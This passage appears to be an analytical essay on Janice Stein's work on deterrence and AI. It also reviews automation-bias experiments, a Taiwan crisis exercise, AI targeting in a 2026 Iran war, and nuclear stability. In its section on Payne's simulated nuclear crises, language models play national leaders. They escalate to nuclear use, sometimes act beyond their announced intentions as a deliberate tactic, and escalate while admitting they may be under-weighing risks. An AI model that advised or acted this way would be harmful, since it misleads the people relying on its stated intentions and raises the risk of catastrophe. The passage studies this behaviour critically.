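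The lecture's other Afghan case concerns people who had helped Canada and needed visas to get through the airport gates. Some had waited years for an answer. Stein proposes training an AI on refugees whom Canada had accepted or rejected in the past, measuring its error rate, and using it to produce a list within 48 hours. Officials could then weigh this rate against the harm done by delay. But the error rate would only measure how often the system disagreed with earlier officials. If they had wrongly refused one applicant in ten, a system that copied them perfectly would score zero errors and keep refusing the same kinds of people. Stein expects the system to inherit some of the earlier officials' biases, but argues that the department would at least know something about them in advance.

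### Time and Vladimir Putin

Stein says of Kabul that "time really mattered", and accurate prediction gives decision-makers time. She does not mention the crises of 1962 and 1973, in which leaders also needed time. She also does not consider that AI might shorten the time for a decision, for instance because an adversary has it too. The lecture does not discuss escalation. The word came up once in the discussion, when Lindsay listed it among the security concerns that he thought did not explain Russia's war.

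Stein came closest to her earlier work on the psychology of deterrence when a listener asked whether AI and models can work on erratic autocrats who decide alone. She replied that psychology finds patterns that hold for perhaps two-thirds of people but does not show whether a particular leader is one of them, so no general model could predict with any precision what Putin would do. She said that the 7,000-word article on Ukraine he had published the summer before would get lost among ten million data points, but that an analyst who knew the history and culture would see its importance.

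The example is outdated because a current language model can read the whole article and give it special weight if an analyst asks. Her point about general patterns still holds, and it applies equally to the psychology of deterrence. A government that knows leaders often misread threats cannot predict from that alone whether a particular leader will misread a particular threat.

### The panel of 22 April 2022

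The Friday event was titled "Artificial Intelligence vs. Natural Stupidity", according to the University of Toronto's *U of T event explores the 'myths of technology'*. The fullest account is the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Munk School panel explores how information technologies affect the realities of war*. Much of the discussion concerned an argument that Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb had made in "Prediction and Judgment", an article in the journal *International Security*.

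Lindsay and Goldfarb make an economic argument. AI makes statistical prediction cheaper, but a decision also requires data to predict from and judgement about which outcomes matter and how much. When one input gets cheaper, people use more of it and need more of the inputs that go with it. The two therefore expect data and judgement to become "both more valuable and more contested".

Suppose a model gives a 30 percent chance that Kabul will fall within two weeks, and count the harm of an unnecessary evacuation as 1. If starting too late would be four times as bad, waiting has an expected harm of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and evacuating has an expected harm of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the government should evacuate. If starting too late would be only twice as bad, the expected harm of waiting falls to 0.6, which is less than 0.7, so the government should wait. The forecast is the same in both cases, and even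 with a better model ministers would still have to decide which ratio to use. In her lecture, Stein asked the civil servants which harm they would advise the government to minimise, and left the question open.

Lindsay concluded that in war, AI works best on administrative tasks that an organisation has already structured, and worst in active conflict, where uncertainty is greatest. He also concluded that an enemy can corrupt the data, and that systems meant to reduce uncertainty often become new sources of it. Earlier in the week he had told the civil servants about a neighbour whose company was trying to build a camera system to spot crushed beer cans on a production line, and who kept having trouble with glare and beads of moisture. He thought people who expected AI to produce a national intelligence estimate should look at a system like that first.

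Stein was reported as saying that small, cheap Turkish drones had been decisive against Russia's "clunky, old-fashioned approach" with tanks. Her point was more about cheap weapons than AI, since human crews flew those drones remotely. Russian air defences made the Turkish drones much less useful later in 2022, but even cheaper drones then became central to the war, which supports her general point.

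She also said that democracies have a "huge advantage" in applying new technology, because open discussion helps them overcome its problems. That is plausible, although open discussion in Washington and Ottawa had not produced a good forecast for Kabul. That same week she told the civil servants that China now led in some important areas, and that Canada should send students and faculty there to learn. She did not connect the advantage of democracies to deterrence. A reader might ask whether open argument makes a government less likely to misread an adversary, but Israel was a democracy when it misread its adversaries in 1973.

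Lindsay and Stein both treated AI as largely absent from the Ukrainian battlefield. They were judging the first two months of the invasion, and even then the claim was slightly too strong, since Ukraine's defence ministry had begun using facial-recognition software in March 2022. The claim is now badly out of date. *How is technology changing warfare?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, credits AI-enabled drones with making the war a more even fight for Ukraine. By March 2026 a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was discussing AI for target identification and faster battlefield decisions, in a programme listed under CSET's *Trump Iran Israel* (2026).

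### After ChatGPT

Stein commented publicly on AI more often once chatbots became popular, but many of her comments are available only as summaries. She appears on a weekly podcast with Rudyard Griffiths, who chairs the Munk Debates, a Toronto series of public debates. According to the Munk Debates summary of an episode on ChatGPT's debut, the two explained why the chatbot might give open societies an advantage over authoritarian ones. That argument fits what Stein had said in April 2022.

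Two 2023 episodes of Munk Debates' *Friday Focus* covered a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The first, on 12 May, previewed the debate, in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. In the second, on 23 June, the day after the debate, Stein and Griffiths discussed which arguments had affected the audience most. The Munk Debates summary lists the issues as questions without Stein's answers, so it does not show which side, if either, she favoured.

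Stein was much more definite about weapons in *Educating for the Future*, an RBC podcast from after ChatGPT's release, than she had been on the April 2022 panel. Asked why a scholar of conflict had taken up AI, she answered that "AI is the future of conflict studies". She said that every significant weapon would run on AI and that she could not imagine a battlefield even five years ahead that it had not transformed. She was talking about weapons and targeting, and did not say how they would affect the leaders who have to interpret each other's threats. Most of the conversation was about teaching, including her remark that people "learn best by doing".

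On 12 June 2025 Stein spoke in Ottawa on "21st Century Geoeconomics: Geopolitics, Trade, and Artificial Intelligence". Trinity College (2025) advertised the talk as an account of how trade policy and AI are fusing economics and security. The invitation does not show what Stein argued.

### Coercion, sovereignty and China

On 30 March 2026, Stein took part in *Canada and AI Sovereignty* (2026), a Munk School event on a report by two of the school's fellows, Sean Mullin and Jaxson Khan. They define sovereignty as freedom from coercion, since no middle power can build all of its own AI. Lowey (2026), in *Fully sovereign AI is not possible for Canada*, reports that Stein applied this definition to the choice of a cloud provider, saying that an American company would expose Canadian data to US law in a way that a Korean one might not. She also said that trade obligations make it hard for Canada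 to favour its own firms, that the government has too few people who understand the technology, and that European AI regulation had been "an absolute disaster" because it went too far. Lowey quotes no evidence for the claim about European regulation.

Podcast summaries from the same year make her position on regulation less clear. One Munk Debates summary criticises a laissez-faire attitude to AI, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find and exploit weaknesses in major operating systems. Another, for 5 June 2026, criticises Canada's AI strategy for having no plan to counter the power of the technology giants. Neither summary separates Stein's views from Griffiths's. The June episode also asked how Iranian strikes on American allies affected the credibility of US security guarantees. This is a question about deterrence, but the summary does not connect it to AI.

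Stein explained what she meant by coercion in Ontario Teachers' *Thoughts on a changing global order from Janice Stein*, a 2026 interview for the Canadian pension fund. She said a country can store its data on its own soil and still depend on an American cloud company, which a US president who declared an emergency could order to stop updating the servers. She proposes that Canada share infrastructure with countries she does not expect to coerce it, such as Germany and South Korea.

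A threat to withhold updates until Canada changed some policy would be compellence in the terms of Stein's earlier work, though she does not use the word or mention that work here. Her solution also requires a government to judge which partners will never make such a threat, and she had found that leaders were bad at judging other governments' intentions.

Elsewhere in the interview she says that AI is automating cognition for the first time, and at a pace most institutions are unfit to handle. She declines to give a probability that AI could disrupt finance far more severely than the crisis of 2007–09 did. Instead, she would have an attacking red team and a defending blue team work out stories of how it could happen. In 2022 she had valued AI because its error rate could be measured, but there is nothing to measure for a disaster with no track record. She made this argument in her 2023 article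 on radical uncertainty, though she does not cite it in the interview.

Stein believes war between the United States and China is "off the table" because, given the weapons both countries have, no conceivable leader of either would start one. She says she told the political scientist Graham Allison that he was wrong about the "Thucydides trap", in which a rising power threatens the leading one and they end up fighting. The two countries compete over technology instead, above all AI, and she thinks both are struggling with it. The United States is not making good use of its advantages or its allies, while China's leaders fear what citizens might do with freely available models.

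Stein is confident that nobody would start such a war, but this reflects only half of the argument in *We All Lost the Cold War*, since Kennedy and Khrushchev did not want a war either but came close to one. Her confidence is also hard to reconcile with her 2023 reply to the critics of Biden's caution. She does not explain why American and Chinese leaders would be easier to predict, or whether AI-powered weapons would make an unwanted war between them more likely.

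## AI advice and machine speed in crises

Stein has mostly discussed AI as a forecasting tool or a weapon, rather than as an adviser to a leader who must interpret a threat. Her theory of how human leaders behave still suggests three expectations about AI advice, though these are inferences and she has not made the claims herself.

- **Leaders will use AI advice to support what they already want.** Leaders with a motivated bias can discount a warning from software as easily as one from an intelligence chief.
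- **Models built on past data will mislead in crises without precedent**, much as Israel's rule about Egyptian air power did in 1973.
- **Faster action will remove the pauses in which leaders learn.** Learning by doing depends on waiting to see how the adversary reacts.

The opposite could also happen. Software might keep listing evidence that an official would leave out for fear of harming their career, such as differences between this autumn's troop movements and last year's exercise. Quicker analysis could also give leaders more time to think. The evidence on these effects is indirect because researchers cannot run experiments on heads of government in a nuclear crisis.

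### Who follows the machine

AI decision support is software that sorts information, makes predictions or recommends actions while a human keeps the formal authority to decide. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for automation bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as fully tested.

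People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, and these rates measure reliance on AI better than they measure excessive reliance.

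Self-confident participants were also less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Political leaders are usually confident in their own judgement, so they may be more likely to ignore AI advice than to follow it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the public. Training may explain the difference, though the authors say they cannot prove it.

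They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would mean that distrust was far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The authors say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions. That makes about 524 rounds with AI advice, and they count 516, so their total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had no reason to switch.

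Neither experiment tests motivated bias, because no participant needed the aircraft to be hostile. A better test would be to give the same AI forecast to officials who favour an attack and officials who oppose one, then reverse the forecast and check whether each group trusts it only when it supports their position.

An exercise at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, came closer to a real cabinet discussion. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe asking technology and regional experts to work through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The AI assistant was also hypothetical. The account does not give the number of participants or describe a comparison group, so its observations are better treated as hypotheses than findings.

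When the organisers offered an AI assistant that could recommend military options, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked, and they wanted to check its advice against that of the human specialists in the room. This gave them more to discuss, and Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that the AI could slow a decision down. They thought it might break up groupthink by raising options that everyone had neglected, or make groupthink worse if people were afraid to contradict the AI, whose presence one expert compared to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

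Chivvis and Kavanagh also noted that the richest agencies would probably build the best AI systems. If the Pentagon owned the leading system, that system might reflect the Pentagon's assumptions. AI could then support what powerful officials already wanted, even if no one misused its output, because those officials would have chosen the data and the questions.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

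In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The leaders were thinly disguised versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev. One was a young, Harvard-educated president, and the other was an experienced party boss fond of dramatic gestures.

The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of accidentally becoming more severe, and the opponent could not tell when this had happened by accident.

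Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated an already severe choice by GPT-5.2. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

The rules help to explain this. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would usually lose ground. The game is therefore poor evidence of how strongly a model would resist using nuclear weapons in other circumstances. The differences between models playing by the same rules tell us more, especially their records with and without a deadline:

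| Wins–losses against other models | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost. With a deadline, its median peak rose from 175 to 900 on an escalation scale where 450 marks the first use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out war. This fits the expectation that time pressure makes crises more dangerous. But the sample is small, and Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the effect of the deadline cannot be fully separated from the effect of the scenarios.

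The forecasts are better evidence for the expectation about past data. In one game, Claude was close to victory with one turn left. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without following through, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's repeated bluffs might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted that the opponent would go no further than a threat. Israeli analysts had made a similar mistake in 1973.

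Payne's simulation shows how three models behaved when he gave them a leader's role and a game to win. It also shows the kind of argument a model might offer a president, but not whether the president would accept it, because no humans took part. A human leader has other advisers, fears dying in a nuclear war and can ask the model to argue the opposite case. Leaders can also reject advice, as Kennedy did when some of his advisers wanted to bomb Cuba. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

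A leader who wanted to escalate might still get a well-written justification from the model. Asking the model to examine its own biases would not necessarily help. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and escalated sharply on the same turn.

### The Iran war

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform from Palantir with Anthropic's Claude running inside it. A little over three months into the war, Jack Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described Maven on the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. He said it draws on 170 sources of information and uses AI to detect, classify and track objects, among other tasks. He added that it was fair to ask how much of its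 work was AI and how much was simply matching and combining data.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to military figures cited by Patricia Brennan, an American air force officer, in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said AI had reduced some processes from hours or days to seconds. Another commander said that threat warnings now reached aircrews in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes. Both commanders had reasons to praise the system, but it is plausible that AI made operations faster. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, an American army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with twenty people instead of more than two thousand.

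A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though this does not mean that officers spent only 86 seconds on each. In deliberate targeting, planners choose and check targets in advance. In dynamic targeting, they respond to something that appears during the fighting, and Shanahan said the whole process could take less than ten minutes. A senior commander usually has to approve the strike, but Shanahan worried that pressure to find more targets would make approval a formality.

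On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. American officials confirmed US involvement to reporters, but by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings, so AI's part in the error remains unclear. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. Such an error would be an example of unmotivated bias.

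Faster targeting is different from a faster decision to go to war, since a president could take months to decide and then fight at machine speed. Maven helps commanders find targets and choose what to strike. Whether Iran would give in, how it would retaliate and whether the war was worth fighting are separate questions. The accounts by O'Connor, Brennan and the Council's panel cover the fighting and do not show that AI advised President Donald Trump on whether to start the war.

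Speed could still affect that decision indirectly, by making leaders expect smaller losses from war. The leader in the earlier example values a prize at 100, sees a one-in-two chance that the defender will fight, and stays put because war would bring losses of 200. If fast targeting persuades the leader that those losses would be only 50, attacking has an expected value of 100 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5 = +25.

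Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and that the Iran war had surprised them. His remarks do not establish what Trump expected beforehand. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

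Shanahan said that Iran had chosen not to fight the United States on conventional terms. It used thousands of cheap drones, apparently without AI, and attacked Gulf oil and gas facilities as well as military sites. In 1973 Sadat also planned around a stronger enemy's advantages. A government cannot learn from a faster targeting system how much its adversary is willing to endure.

The war only partly supports the expectation that pauses would be lost. The opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within a day, so Washington did not take a small step and wait for a reaction. This was a strategic choice that AI made easier to carry out. Political leaders could still stop and think. At the Council's panel, the moderator described something resembling a ceasefire, though both sides kept testing it. The people who most clearly lost time were those checking targets.

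### Time to retaliate

Leaders could lose the time to think in a nuclear crisis. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that this danger depends mainly on how confident states are in their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as second-strike capability. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait and check a warning, but one that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes has more reason to automate its warning system, let officers launch without further orders, or fire before enemy missiles land. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than the United States.

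The 1973 alert fits this argument quite well. Brezhnev could ignore it partly because doing so did not put the Soviet arsenal at risk. But AI could also weaken a state's confidence in its arsenal if drones and sensors seemed able to track its submarines and mobile missile launchers. Horowitz doubts they could do this reliably, since a launcher can move before a strike arrives. A frightened government might not share his doubts, and Stein's work describes many governments that misjudged military threats.

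Horowitz also explains how AI could give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need 10 to confirm the launch, the leader has 20 left. Software that confirmed it in 2 minutes would leave 28. The gain depends on the software being right, and developers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there is no large record of real ones. In 1983 a Soviet warning system, which did not use machine learning, reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. An officer who trusted the system more might have reported an attack.

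Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and to judge it more accurately with experience. This seems reasonable for tools that soldiers use every day, but nuclear crises are so rare that leaders may never get that experience. Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the wider debate.

Other work suggests that AI could increase misperception even between states with secure arsenals. In the Taiwan exercise, Chivvis and Kavanagh gave the experts intelligence that China had built AI deep into its decision-making and removed the human from the process. The experts could no longer tell whether a Chinese move reflected a person's intention or a machine's. Chivvis and Kavanagh also cite an experiment by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg on accidental killings of Americans. Participants were more willing to retaliate when the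 weapon responsible used AI than when a human alone operated it.

AI-generated scenarios could add to the problem if planners used them to rehearse a crisis. Payne hopes that models can play thousands of crises to test deterrence arrangements, provided that researchers first compare the models' reasoning with that of humans. In his own games, Claude often deliberately did more than it had announced, as a tactic, but GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control. A planner who used GPT-5.2 to play a foreign leader might come to expect the real leader to reason the same way.

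An example in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, raises a similar concern about differing national ideas of deterrence. In a scenario about Chinese strikes on nuclear infrastructure, Gemini rejected an American nuclear strike as disproportionate and recommended a nuclear threat instead, on the grounds that it would set "a firm, unambiguous red line" and make China stop. That would be compellence, and it works only if Beijing reads the threat as Washington intends. This is a single answer, but it repeats the assumption about clear signals that Stein and her colleagues criticized in 1985.

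Horowitz's argument is more useful for predicting which governments will automate dangerously. Misperception better explains how a crisis could escalate between governments that have not done so. Horowitz proposes, among other things, an agreement to share information about autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, which would help with both problems. A government whose drone had malfunctioned would then have an established way to tell its adversary, though the adversary would still have to believe the explanation.
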